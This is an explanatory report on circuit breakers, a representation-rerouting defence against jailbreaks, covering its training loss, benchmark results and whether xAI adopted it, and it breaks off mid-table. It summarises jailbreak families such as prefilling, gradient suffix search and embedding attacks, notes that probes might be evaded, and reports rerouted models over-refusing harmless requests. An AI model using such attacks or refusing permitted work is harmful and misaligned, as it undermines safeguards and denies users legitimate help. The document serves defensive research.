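# Circuit breakers and frontier AI developers: whether labs adopt outside safety techniques, and why

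## How circuit breakers work and what their inventors reported

Circuit breakers are a technique for stopping an AI language model from producing harmful text. Researchers at the security company Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety introduced it in 2024. Earlier safety training mostly taught models to decline harmful requests. The new technique changes a model's internal processing so that it breaks down once the model starts a harmful answer, ideally no matter how an attacker worded the request. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reported that the technique cut the success rate of attacks on two small open models by about 90%.

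The phrase has other uses. Software engineers give the name to a mechanism that stops sending work to an overloaded service; Slack's *Slowing Down to Speed Up* is an account of one that kept failures from spreading between the company's internal systems. Stock exchanges use it for a halt in trading after a steep fall in prices. Both are emergency stops on a system as a whole. The circuit breakers here sit inside a model's trained weights and interrupt a single answer. (An early version of the paper called the technique "short circuiting", and Zou and colleagues kept the electrical image when they renamed it.)

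### Refusals, jailbreaks and filters

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which train the most capable general-purpose models, are called frontier developers, or labs. A California law, SB 53, which the policy archive AGORA published as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million.

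In refusal training, labs fine-tune a model to decline harmful requests, using examples or ratings that favour a refusal over a harmful answer. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to help anyway. Some jailbreaks are stories or role-plays that people write by hand, and others are strings of near-gibberish that a program finds by trial and error.

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and add a classifier, a separate model (also called a filter or guard model) that reads prompts or answers and blocks those that break a policy. In *HarmBench*, a benchmark for attacks and defences, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) called filtering the most widely used defence in production. They also noted the known weakness that a jailbroken model can help its user get past an output filter, for instance by writing the answer in code. They therefore favoured combining filters with defences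 built into the model.

Circuit breakers are one of the built-in defences, and they differ from refusal training in how they work inside the model. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token is represented by a list of several thousand numbers. These lists, called representations or activations, encode what the model is processing at that point, including fairly abstract properties such as whether a request is harmful.

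*Representation Engineering* (2023), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, divides work on activations into reading and control. Reading means locating a concept in the activations. According to the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), this is usually done by feeding the network contrasting pairs of inputs and comparing the activations they produce. Control means changing the activations to steer what the model does. The 2023 paper cautions that what works for reading a concept does not necessarily work for controlling it.

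### Representation rerouting, step by step

The main circuit-breaker method, representation rerouting, trains a model to replace the internal states that lead to harmful output with other states. Zou and colleagues argued that a defender who covers those harmful states need not foresee the many possible jailbreaks, because every attack has to bring the model to a state from which it can write the harmful answer.

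Training requires two sets of text. The *circuit breaker set* holds examples that put the model into harmful states, and the *retain set* holds examples on which the model's behaviour should not change. To build the circuit breaker set, the researchers prompted an uncensored language model to write short harmful requests, with harmful answers, across many categories. They planned to test on HarmBench, so they discarded any example with a BLEU score (a measure of shared phrases) above 0.3 against one of HarmBench's standard behaviours. This filter removes near-copies but not examples on the same topics. The retain set combined UltraChat, a collection of instructional conversations, with XSTest, a set of prompts for catching exaggerated refusals.

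If a model already refuses well, showing it a harmful request followed by a harmful answer may produce an internal state of refusal, which the training should not disrupt. For Meta's Llama-3, the researchers therefore deleted the request from some examples and kept only the harmful answer. They also added refusals to the retain set. When they reran the training without the answer-only examples, average attack success rose from 2.5% to 5.8%. Leaving out the refusals instead lowered it to 0.6%, but also made the model less capable.

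The training itself changes only a small add-on to the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised these add-ons, called low-rank adapters, as a cheap way to fine-tune very large models. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input x by a big table of weights, W₀. The adapter leaves W₀ frozen and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A:

h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights. If B has 10 columns and A has 10 rows, together they contain 20,000 weights, and training changes only those. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is identical to the original at first. After training, an engineer can add BA to W₀ and store the sum, so the model has the same size and speed as the original.

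One step of rerouting then goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of examples from the circuit breaker set and another from the retain set.
2. Run both batches through the frozen original model and through the model with adapters, and record the representations in each.
3. For the harmful batch, compute the rerouting loss, which measures how far the two models' representations still point the same way.
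4. For the harmless batch, compute the retain loss, which measures how far the adapted model has drifted from the original.
5. Weight the two losses, add them, and adjust the adapters to make the total smaller.

Write h for the original model's representation of some text and h′ for the adapted model's. The rerouting loss is

L_s = ReLU(cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so the loss falls to zero at a right angle and training pushes the vectors no further apart. Pushing further would not help because an exactly opposite vector would hold the same information with the signs reversed.

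The retain loss is the ordinary straight-line (L2) distance between the two representations:

L_r = ‖h − h′‖₂

The total at step t, out of T steps, is L = c_s L_s + c_r L_r, with coefficients that shift as training goes on:

c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T

Here α is a constant that sets the overall strength, and the two coefficients always add up to α. At the start, all the weight is on breaking harmful states, and preservation gets equal weight only at the last step.

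This example shows how the parts work together, using two numbers per representation instead of thousands. Suppose the original model represents a harmful text as (3, 4) and a harmless one as (2, 1), and that α is 10, the value the researchers used for Llama-3. The adapted model's vectors below are invented, but the calculations follow the method.

| Point in training | c_s | c_r | Harmful text, adapted model | L_s | Harmless text, adapted model | L_r | Total loss |
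|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (t = 0) | 10 | 0 | (3, 4) | 1.0 | (2, 1) | 0 | 10 |
| Halfway (t = T/2) | 7.5 | 2.5 | (5, 0) | 0.6 | (2.3, 1.4) | 0.5 | 5.75 |
| End (t = T) | 5 | 5 | (4, −3) | 0 | (2.06, 1.08) | 0.1 | 0.5 |

At the start, the two models produce the same vectors, so the cosine is 1 and the whole loss comes from the harmful text. Halfway through, the harmful vector has turned to (5, 0). Its dot product with (3, 4) is 15 and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 15/25, or 0.6. The harmless vector has moved half a unit from its original position, and the growing c_r increases the penalty for that shift. By the end, the harmful vector is (4, −3), at a right angle to its original direction because the dot product, 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3), is zero. The harmless vector is nearly back in place. If the harmful vector had turned further, to (0, −5), the cosine would have been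 −0.8 and ReLU would still have returned zero.

The loss does not specify a new direction for the harmful vector. In two dimensions, only one line is at a right angle to (3, 4), but in thousands of dimensions a vector has a vast space of directions at right angles to it. Most of these directions have no meaning in the model's later layers, so the model tends to produce nonsense or nothing at all. In Zou and colleagues' illustration, a model under attack writes the first line of a set of dangerous instructions and then outputs only end-of-text markers.

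They also tried other targets. One came from RMU, an earlier method intended to make models unlearn hazardous knowledge, and pushes harmful representations toward a fixed random direction. On Llama-3, this loss failed to converge. A variant with random positive vectors did converge, but average attack success was 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss. On Mistral-7B, an open model from the French company, RMU's loss reduced attack success more than the cosine loss did (2.8% against 7.0%), but the model scored lower on a test of general ability (7.1 against 7.5). The case for the cosine loss, as the paper presents it, therefore rests on stability and the balance between safety and usefulness.

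Training took only 20 minutes on a single A100, a data-centre graphics chip. For both models, the researchers placed adapters in layers 0 to 20, applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20, and trained for 150 steps with a batch size of 16.

The inventors then checked whether the mechanism worked as predicted. They gave Llama-3 the first words of an answer explaining how to make an illegal drug, and compared its representations with and without circuit breakers, token by token. At layer 5, before the layers they had targeted, little changed. From layer 10 on, the representations diverged sharply while the model was still reading the supplied words, before it had generated anything. When they disguised the drug's name with hyphens, Mistral began to answer, and the circuit breaker took effect a few words later. The lengths of the vectors also often rose sharply, although the rerouting loss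 depends only on direction. A developer could watch for this increase and replace the garbled output with a proper message.

### The 2024 tests

Zou and colleagues took their test questions from HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues had published earlier the same year (the two papers share several authors). HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images. Its makers used the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI as a guide, so the benchmark roughly covers what developers themselves forbid. The main measure is the attack success rate, the percentage of test cases in which the model produces the behaviour the attacker wanted.

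HarmBench uses a classifier to judge whether a model's answer is harmful. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), this classifier approximates human judgments about as well as GPT-4 does. The circuit-breaker researchers also checked its results by hand. Manual checks are especially important for a defence that produces garbled text, because an automatic judge can mistake a broken answer for a harmful one.

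They ran ten conditions. One was a plain harmful request with no attack. The rest fall into a few families:

- **Jailbreaks in text.** These included prompts that people had written (Manual), three automated methods that produce readable prompts (AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP-T), and translation into six languages from Mandarin to Guarani (Multilingual).
- **GCG**, which uses the model's own gradients to search for a string of characters that makes a harmful answer likely.
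- **Prefilling**, in which the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and the model has to continue from there.
- **Attacks on the internals.** The input embedding attack skips text altogether and optimises the numbers that enter the first layer. The RepE attack adds a "harmful" direction to the model's activations while it runs.

The last two attacks require full access to the model's weights. The researchers included them to represent the worst case, and called the embedding attack unrealistically strong.

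The figures below are attack success rates in per cent, so lower is better. "Adversarially trained" refers to R2D2, a Mistral model that the HarmBench team trained against GCG attacks.

| Condition | Llama-3-8B, refusal training | Llama-3-8B, with rerouting | Mistral-7B, refusal training | Mistral-7B, adversarially trained | Mistral-7B, with rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 |
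| Manual | 8.3 | 0.0 | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 |
| AutoDAN | 3.7 | 0.0 | 93.4 | 21.1 | 0.0 |
| TAP-T | 17.4 | 2.1 | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 |
| PAIR | 18.7 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
| GCG | 44.5 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| Multilingual | 19.3 | 3.5 | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| Prefilling | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 |
| Input embedding | 80.4 | 9.6 | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 |
| RepE | 91.2 | 8.7 | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 |
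| Average | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 |

The average compliance rate fell by 90% for Llama-3 and by 87% for Mistral. The difference from refusal training is clearest with prefilling, where the attacker supplies the opening of the answer. Llama-3's refusals held up fairly well against most readable jailbreaks, but the model complied 84.9% of the time under prefilling. Rerouting reduced that to 3.3%, as one would expect from a defence that acts on the model's internal state partway through an answer.

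An average across attacks makes any defence look stronger than it is, though, because a real attacker picks the method that works. Against the rerouted Mistral, the most successful method was PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it gets through. It succeeded 23.3% of the time. Against Llama-3, the most successful method was an attack on input embeddings, at 9.6%. That figure may be too low, since Schwinn and Geisler (2024) soon argued in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the paper had overestimated the method's robustness to embedding attacks.

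The attacks were "unseen" in the sense that the rerouting data contained no attacks, whereas R2D2 had trained against GCG specifically. But the researchers chose settings such as α by looking at a fixed collection of attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set. That is still some exposure, though much weaker than training on attacks, and HarmBench keeps its validation behaviours separate from its test behaviours. The paper gives no error bars, so small gaps between two columns deserve little weight.

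Robustness to new attacks is also different from robustness to new kinds of harm. The researchers split their training data into six categories of harm, trained a separate Llama-3 model on each, and tested every model on all six. Each model did well on the category it was trained on. Its results on the other categories depended largely on how similar they were to its training data, and training on a narrow category such as cybercrime generalized less well than training on a broad one such as illegal activities. A developer who used rerouting would therefore still have to decide in advance which harms to cover.

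The models seemed to lose very little general ability. On MT-Bench, which scores a model's answers to open-ended questions out of ten, Llama-3 went from 8.05 to 8.00 and Mistral from 7.60 to 7.53. The average over six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 68.8 to 68.3 for Llama-3 and stayed at 65.4 for Mistral. Scores on individual tests varied more. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, both models dropped by about two points.

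Circuit breakers increased over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Zou and colleagues measured it on 500 non-toxic English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Mistral's refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4%, and Llama-3's nearly tripled, from 2.2% to 6.2%, which is 20 more refusals. The researchers reported higher rates for the adversarially trained Mistral (10.6%) and for Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model (20.6%).

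Rerouting did not beat R2D2, the adversarially trained model in these tests, on every attack. R2D2 did better against GCG, the attack it had trained on, and against translated requests. It did far worse against PAIR, TAP-T and prefilling, which supports the complaint that adversarial training protects mainly against attacks it has seen. R2D2 also scored 6.00 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.60 for the refusal-trained Mistral, but the two models differed in more than adversarial training because R2D2 had gone through only supervised fine-tuning. The paper puts the loss from adversarial training at over 8%, much less than the gap between those scores would suggest.

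### Cygnet, images and agents

The paper's strongest results came from Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that combined circuit breakers with other representation-control methods. Attacks never succeeded in nine of the ten conditions, while the embedding attack succeeded 7.9% of the time, for an average of 0.8% across all ten. Cygnet also scored higher than the original Llama-3 on MT-Bench (8.21) and on the six standard tests (71.9). The researchers described the reduction in harmful output as roughly two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100, but the drop from 38.1% to 0.8% is a factor of nearly 50. Because Cygnet combined several methods, its scores do not show how much rerouting alone contributed.

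For images, the researchers applied rerouting to the language part of LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that accepts pictures along with text. The attack made small changes to a picture's pixels, over 1,000 rounds of optimisation, until the model tended to comply with the accompanying harmful request. On 133 pairs of image and request, the original model complied 91.0% of the time under this attack and the rerouted model 14.3%. A written instruction to refuse unsafe questions cut compliance from 77.4% to 12.0% without an attack, but did not help under attack, when compliance was 96.2%.

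The agent test used 100 requests for harmful actions through function calls, the structured commands a model uses to send an email or open a web page. Llama-3-8B-Instruct carried out 58% of them when asked directly, and 82% when the researchers forced its reply to begin with the name of a function, an option that major providers offer. Rerouting reduced these rates to 8% and 14%, with no loss on a standard test of function calling. The harmful requests all came from the user, so the test did not cover indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page or document that the agent reads for an innocent user.

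### Harmfulness probing

If harmful states are recognisable enough to reroute, a developer might instead monitor the model for them and stop it when they appear. Zou and colleagues also tested this approach, which they called harmfulness probing. A probe is a small classifier that scores a model's representations without changing the model, and it belongs to the reading side of representation engineering.

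They trained their probes on the same harmful and harmless data used to train the rerouted models. One probe was linear, meaning it took a weighted sum of the activations. The other was a small neural network with two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units. Both used activations from a single layer (the 16th in Mistral, the last in Llama-3) and scored each token of the answer as the model generated it. If any token scored above a threshold, the system stopped and replaced the answer with a refusal. For a fair comparison, the researchers set the threshold so that the probes blocked about as many harmless WildChat prompts as the rerouted models refused.

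These are the average attack success rates over five conditions: no attack, manual jailbreaks, TAP-T, GCG and the embedding attack.

| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training alone | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| With linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| With small neural-network probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| With rerouting | 11.2% | 3.1% |

Rerouting did better overall on both models, but the probes achieved most of the same improvement. On Mistral, the neural-network probe did better than rerouting against manual jailbreaks (5.2% versus 6.8%) and the embedding attack (13.0% versus 15.7%).

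The researchers pointed out that the attacks targeted the model and took no account of the probe, so an attacker who knew about the probe and optimised against it might do better than these figures suggest. But the probes might also improve with more work, since the paper is about rerouting and its probes were a first attempt, with two simple designs that each used one layer. The researchers left further work on probes for later and noted that a developer could use both methods at once. The probe is attractive for a company with a model already in service because the company can add or remove it without retraining the model.

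### The claims over existing defences

Zou and colleagues contrasted their method with three established defences. They argued that refusal training adds a state in which the model declines but leaves the harmful states intact, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still reach them. Adversarial training, they said, protects against the attacks its designers know about but generalises poorly to others, and it tends to reduce capability more as it increases robustness. They described input and output filters as cumbersome, resource-intensive and often still open to attack.

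The evidence for these claims is uneven. The prefilling results support the first claim well. The comparison with adversarial training relied on one model trained against one kind of attack. The main results did not include filters, so the case against them came from earlier literature and an argument about cost.

The argument about compute is sound when the alternative is a guard model, which is a second model that has to process every prompt or answer. Rerouting happens once, in training, and because the adapters merge into the weights, the finished model runs as fast as the original. Circuit breakers save much less compared with a probe, which only does a little arithmetic on activations the model has already computed.

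The authors also noted that the method targets content a model should never produce for anyone, so it does not defend against attacks with other aims, such as fooling an image classifier into giving the wrong label. They limited their claim to single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message and gets one answer. All the language-model tests used open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to retrain on one chip in under half an hour, so the paper did not test rerouting at frontier scale. Mazeika and colleagues had found that robustness to attack did not depend on a model's size, which gives some reason to expect similar results on larger models, but their finding concerned other defences.

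## What the public record shows about developers' use of circuit breakers

In February 2025 xAI, the maker of the Grok models, included circuit breakers in a public list of safeguards it might use. By August it had removed them from the list, and the documents it has published since describe other defences. Listing a technique as a possible safeguard is a weak form of adoption, and a company can also use a technique without listing it.

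### Degrees of uptake

In the strict sense, a developer has adopted an outside technique when it uses the technique in a released product. Weaker and less visible kinds of adoption leave different evidence.

| Degree of uptake | Evidence it would leave | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Citing the technique in research | An entry in a paper's references | Whether anyone at the company ran it |
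| Testing it as a baseline | Results next to those of the company's own method | Whether product teams considered it |
| Naming it in a safety policy | A line in a published framework | Whether the company built it |
| Rebuilding it in house | A paper or system card about a defence that works on activations, perhaps without credit | How much the company took from the outside work |
| Licensing it | A contract or a customer announcement | Which models it protects |
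| Deploying it in a product | A statement in a system card, or traces in the model's behaviour | How much of the protection comes from it |

The order is only rough. A company can deploy a rebuilt version of a technique without citing the original, and it can name a technique in a policy before any engineer has tried it. The kinds of uptake that take the least effort are also the easiest to see. Researchers routinely cite each other, while companies often keep contracts confidential, so a search of public documents will tend to find citations and miss licences.

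An outside tester might be able to detect rerouting from garbled answers. But if the developer replaced these with a polite message, the tester would have trouble telling rerouting from an output filter that cuts an answer short.

That leaves developers' own documents as the main evidence, especially safety frameworks and system cards, which xAI usually calls model cards. A safety framework describes how a company intends to handle severe risks across its models, while a system card reports on one model at release. The card is normally the better guide to what is in the product.

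### xAI's frameworks, February 2025 to June 2026

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, xAI agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Its draft, dated February 10 (xAI, 2025), applied only to models that the company had not yet begun to develop. Many of the draft's risk thresholds were still placeholders, written as "X%" with an example beside them.

The draft listed refusal training, circuit breakers, and input and output filters as examples of possible safeguards. xAI described circuit breakers as a use of representation engineering to interrupt the representations behind hazardous outputs, and cited Zou and colleagues' paper in a footnote, so it meant that technique and not an emergency stop for a whole system. Just before the list, xAI wrote in the present tense that it trains Grok to refuse seriously harmful requests, but it did not say that it uses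 circuit breakers. xAI (2025) kept the same list in a revision dated February 20.

In the August 20 version, xAI (2025) removed circuit breakers from the list and added system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. Two later versions kept the August safeguards. xAI (2025) dated one of them December 30 and presented it as complying with SB 53, California's law on frontier developers. The other, from xAI (2026), took effect on June 30, 2026 and uses terms from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

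| Version | How xAI introduced the list | Safeguards on the list |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Examples it "may potentially utilize" | Refusal training; circuit breakers; input and output filters |
| August 2025 | Safeguards it continues to "design and deploy" | Safety training; system prompts; input and output filters |
| December 2025 | As in August | As in August |
| June 2026 | As in August, with "as appropriate" added | Safety training; system prompts; filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics |

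xAI did not explain the change in the safeguards section of any later version. The list's new introduction offers a partial explanation. The February list gave examples of safeguards, but the August list covered deployed ones, so it would have excluded a technique that xAI had never built. The August revision also dropped other tentative ideas from the draft, including an experimental ID system for AI agents and tests of whether a model's preferences lean toward gaining power. Circuit breakers may have been removed as part of the same cleanup. But xAI would also have removed them if it had tried the technique and rejected it.

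In the rest of the August framework, xAI relied on AI filters to block restricted biology and chemistry material, which it counted among its gravest risks. The filters scan conversations for a few narrow topics and return a short message declining to answer. xAI had built a set of harmless and restricted questions on these subjects with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and it required Grok to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. Because the requirement covers only the share of restricted questions answered, xAI could meet it with filters, rerouting or any other method that worked.

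For cyberattacks, xAI wrote in August and December 2025 that it relied on its basic refusal policy because Grok's hacking skills were below those of a human professional. Both versions also listed filters for queries about cyberterrorism. By June 2026, xAI saw a greater risk and wrote that frontier models could give meaningful help with developing exploits and running attacks. It said that it trained its models to refuse such requests and resist jailbreaks, and that it also used moderation filters and monitored live use. It did not describe how it trained them to resist jailbreaks.

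### Dan Hendrycks's advisory role

Dan Hendrycks, one of the circuit-breaker paper's authors, was an adviser to xAI around the time of the draft. He is the executive director of the Center for AI Safety, one of the organisations behind the paper. *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) described him in November 2024 as an adviser to xAI who had just taken on a similar role at the data-labelling company Scale AI. *Dan Hendrycks* (SCAI, 2025), a speaker-style biography from April 2025, still listed the xAI post, dating the appointment to 2023 and putting his pay at a symbolic $1, with no equity.

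Hendrycks also had a research interest in this family of methods. His fellowship project develops representation engineering, according to a *Community Perspective* profile by Schmidt Sciences, the foundation that funds the fellowship.

The draft came out between the two dated accounts of Hendrycks's role, so xAI could easily have learned of the technique from him. None of the three sources connects him to the draft's wording, and xAI's staff could just as well have read the public paper. But his tie to xAI makes the entry weaker evidence that xAI's engineers compared the available defences and chose this one.

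xAI continued to use this group's benchmarks after it stopped listing circuit breakers as a defence. Its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated the same day as the August framework, reports results on several outside benchmarks that Hendrycks co-wrote, including tests of hazardous knowledge (WMDP), of practical virology (VCT), of whether a model lies under pressure (MASK) and of whether it carries out harmful tasks as an agent (AgentHarm). AgentHarm and the circuit-breaker paper share many authors, including Zou.

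### The Grok model cards

The Grok 4 card lists three safeguards against misuse: a refusal policy, a system prompt that contains the policy, and input filters. The filters reject requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. xAI found that with the policy in the prompt, Grok 4 reasoned about it explicitly and refused far more harmful requests. Adding a warning about jailbreaks to the prompt also greatly reduced successful attacks. With these measures, the model answered no more than about 1% of the harmful questions in xAI's internal set, with or without a jailbreak. But xAI wrote both the questions and the prompt, so the figure is little evidence of how well these defences would stop an attacker who designs an attack around them.

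xAI also mentioned that it was exploring additional safeguard mechanisms for future models, and did not name them. If circuit breakers were among them, one would expect to find some sign in the later cards.

The next two cards describe much the same defences. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (September 2025) reports training on demonstrations of correct refusals, a fixed system prompt for API customers, and input filters. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) says the company built the filters by training them on a mix of synthetic and production data and using Grok itself to apply different attacks.

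xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) is more revealing because the company named the research behind the model's training. It reported fine-tuning the model on examples that reason about the refusal policy, and compared this to deliberative alignment, a method that OpenAI researchers published in 2024. For certain domains, it also used techniques similar to OpenAI's "safe-completions", which train a model to make its answer safe instead of choosing between full help and refusal. xAI cited neither circuit breakers nor any other training on representations. Since it openly credited a direct competitor, it would seem to have little reason to hide that it had used a method from an academic paper.

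The same card shows where Grok's defences were still weak. Grok 4.20 violated the policy in 30% of AgentHarm's malicious tasks, even without jailbreaks. On AgentDojo, which tests indirect prompt injection, attacks succeeded 33% of the time. Grok 4's rates were 14% and 2%, though xAI may have tested it with different prompts or safeguards. In response to the AgentHarm result, xAI planned to explore further mitigations, such as real-time safety monitoring.

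Zou and colleagues had reported promising results from rerouting on harmful agent tasks, among other areas. Their test used different tasks and a far smaller model, so it does not predict what rerouting would do for Grok. Still, a published result was available on a problem xAI was reporting, and xAI mentioned a different remedy.

By August 2026 xAI was trading as SpaceXAI. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) attributes refusals to safety fine-tuning, system prompts and, on some products, input and topical filters. It also mentions "cyber-specific safeguards" without describing them. The model gave forbidden help in 0.04% of standard jailbreak attempts, 1.0% of long multi-turn attacks and 3.9% of cases on StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. This card does not mention circuit breakers either.

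### Three readings of xAI's silence

xAI probably does not use circuit breakers in Grok. The draft called them a possibility, later versions dropped them, and the cards for Grok 4, Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.6 attribute the models' safety to other methods. These documents are not proof, because xAI has not said that it rejected the technique, and companies rarely publish the methods they decided against.

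xAI might instead use circuit breakers and keep quiet about it. In the draft and in both later frameworks from 2025, the company reserved the right to redact its publications to protect public safety, national security and its intellectual property. Its frameworks also refer to "a broad variety of techniques" for detecting and blocking abuse, which leaves room for methods it has not named. A developer has a reason for secrecy here, since an attacker who knows about a defence can design an attack against it. The jailbreak results for Grok 4.6 do not settle the matter, because xAI tested its production safeguards together and a hidden component would simply add to the total.

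However, xAI has been fairly open about other defences. It says it publishes the system prompts for its consumer products, which show attackers the exact wording of a safeguard. Disclosing that it uses a well-known technique would reveal less. Secret use of circuit breakers remains possible, but nothing in the documents suggests it.

On a plain reading, xAI's descriptions of its training do not cover rerouting under another name, though a short summary can leave things out. The obvious candidate for such a name is "safety training", which xAI defines as training models to recognise and decline harmful requests. Rerouting instead makes the model's processing break down once harmful output begins. For Grok 4.20, xAI described supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores. Rerouting is neither, because it trains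 the model by comparing its internal vectors with those of a frozen copy.

The documents make it unlikely that xAI uses rerouting under another name, but they leave open whether it now uses harmfulness probes, the small classifiers that Zou and colleagues tested alongside rerouting. In August and December 2025, xAI wrote that it applied classifiers to "user inputs or model outputs", which would exclude probes, because they read the model's activations. In June 2026, xAI shortened this to say that it applied classifiers "to verify safety", which could include probes. The change may mean nothing, since xAI rewrote much of the framework at the same time and two months later still described Grok 4.6's filters as "input and topical".

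In its February draft, xAI described what it might do with models it had not started building, so the draft does not show that it had adopted circuit breakers. xAI named the technique in a safety policy for a time, and there is no public evidence that it went further.

### Other developers

xAI's actions are not evidence about the rest of the industry. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They include OpenAI (Preparedness Framework, version 2), Anthropic (Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2), Google DeepMind (Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0), Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. These companies might name a safeguard in their policies, but the list does not establish whether any of them names rerouting. Showing that the whole industry has ignored circuit breakers would require checking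 each company's current framework and the system cards for its main models.

The result of such a check depends on its date, because companies revise their policies. xAI's draft of February 2025 had an entry on circuit breakers that made the company look like a likely adopter, but the entry was gone six months later. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and updated its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, so version 2.2 is no longer current.

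Microsoft also sells access to other companies' models, and its advice to those customers is a small piece of evidence. Microsoft tells customers, in its Azure cloud catalogue page *Grok 4*, to combine safety instructions in the system prompt with its own content filter, Azure AI Content Safety. It warns that the model may produce kinds of harm the filter does not cover, and advises customers to run their own evaluations before putting the model into production. Both safeguards work without retraining Grok or access to its activations, which suits a company reselling someone else's model. The page does not show how Microsoft protects the models it trains itself.

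METR's list includes no Chinese developer, although Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can test these models directly for signs of circuit breakers. A tester could try a prefilling attack, which supplies the opening of a harmful answer, and check whether the text collapses and the activations lengthen, as Zou and colleagues saw in rerouted models. These signs would only suggest rerouting, since other kinds of training might have similar effects. But a model that readily continues the harmful answer almost certainly has no effective rerouting for that kind of harm, because rerouting worked especially well against prefilling in the 2024 tests.

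## The view that circuit breakers did not meet production needs

The simplest explanation for the lack of known adoption is that circuit breakers were not good enough to put in a product. Zou and colleagues had shown that rerouting blocked most attacks on two small models at little cost to benchmark scores. A safeguard for a service with millions of users has to do more than that:

1. keep harmless requests working;
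2. hold up against attackers who know about it and adapt;
3. survive further training of the model;
4. work on very large models that reason at length and act as agents;
5. be quick to change when the developer's policy changes.

The technical case rests mainly on published tests, which support some of these points much better than others.

### Harmless requests

In 2024, soon after Gray Swan AI released its rerouted Llama-3, independent researchers tested the model on OR-Bench, a benchmark of over-refusal. It refused 38.5% of the prompts, compared with 4% for the original Llama-3. GPT-4o refused 1.5% of the same prompts, and Claude 3 Opus, which had looked very cautious in the inventors' own comparison, refused 9%.

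These rates don't represent ordinary traffic, because OR-Bench deliberately uses harmless questions that share vocabulary with harmful ones, and most everyday requests are not like that. When the same researchers tested 200 real conversations from WildChat, the refusal rate rose from 5.5% to 9%, or seven more prompts. Many refusals in that sample had little to do with safety. The Claude models, for example, declined to write fan fiction about copyrighted characters.

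Small differences in refusal rates matter for a popular product. Raising the rate of wrong refusals from 0.1% to 1% adds 9,000 refusals per million harmless requests. The inventors' own WildChat test found a rise of four percentage points, which would mean 40,000 more refusals per million, though its sample of 500 prompts is too small for a precise estimate. The rise of 34.5 points on OR-Bench applies to borderline requests. If 1% of harmless requests are borderline, it would add 3,450 refusals per million, and if 0.1% are, it would add 345. Most of the extra refusals would probably affect people who work on sensitive subjects, such as doctors and security researchers.

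The testers suspected that the model had started reacting to alarming words instead of judging the whole request. It refused to help someone with Covid who wanted to get treatment "without breaking the law". Another researcher thought this was only a partial explanation, because the model also caught harmful requests without such words, including some in French.

Over-refusal also affects how to interpret the original paper's robustness results. Almost any model becomes harder to attack if it refuses more requests, so some of rerouting's improvement may have come from a stricter line between acceptable and unacceptable requests. The OR-Bench testers made this argument, though they still called the paper a major step forward.

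Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, found similar increases when they trained circuit breakers themselves. To protect against multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker works toward a harmful request over several messages, they added harmful multi-turn conversations to the circuit breaker set. The table gives their results in per cent for Llama-3-8B and for a larger model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The first four rows show how often the models refused harmless prompts on different benchmarks, and the last shows how often ActorAttack, a multi-turn attack, succeeded. X-Boundary is their modified version of the method.

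| Test | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B, X-Boundary | Qwen2.5-14B, original | Qwen2.5-14B, circuit breakers | Qwen2.5-14B, X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
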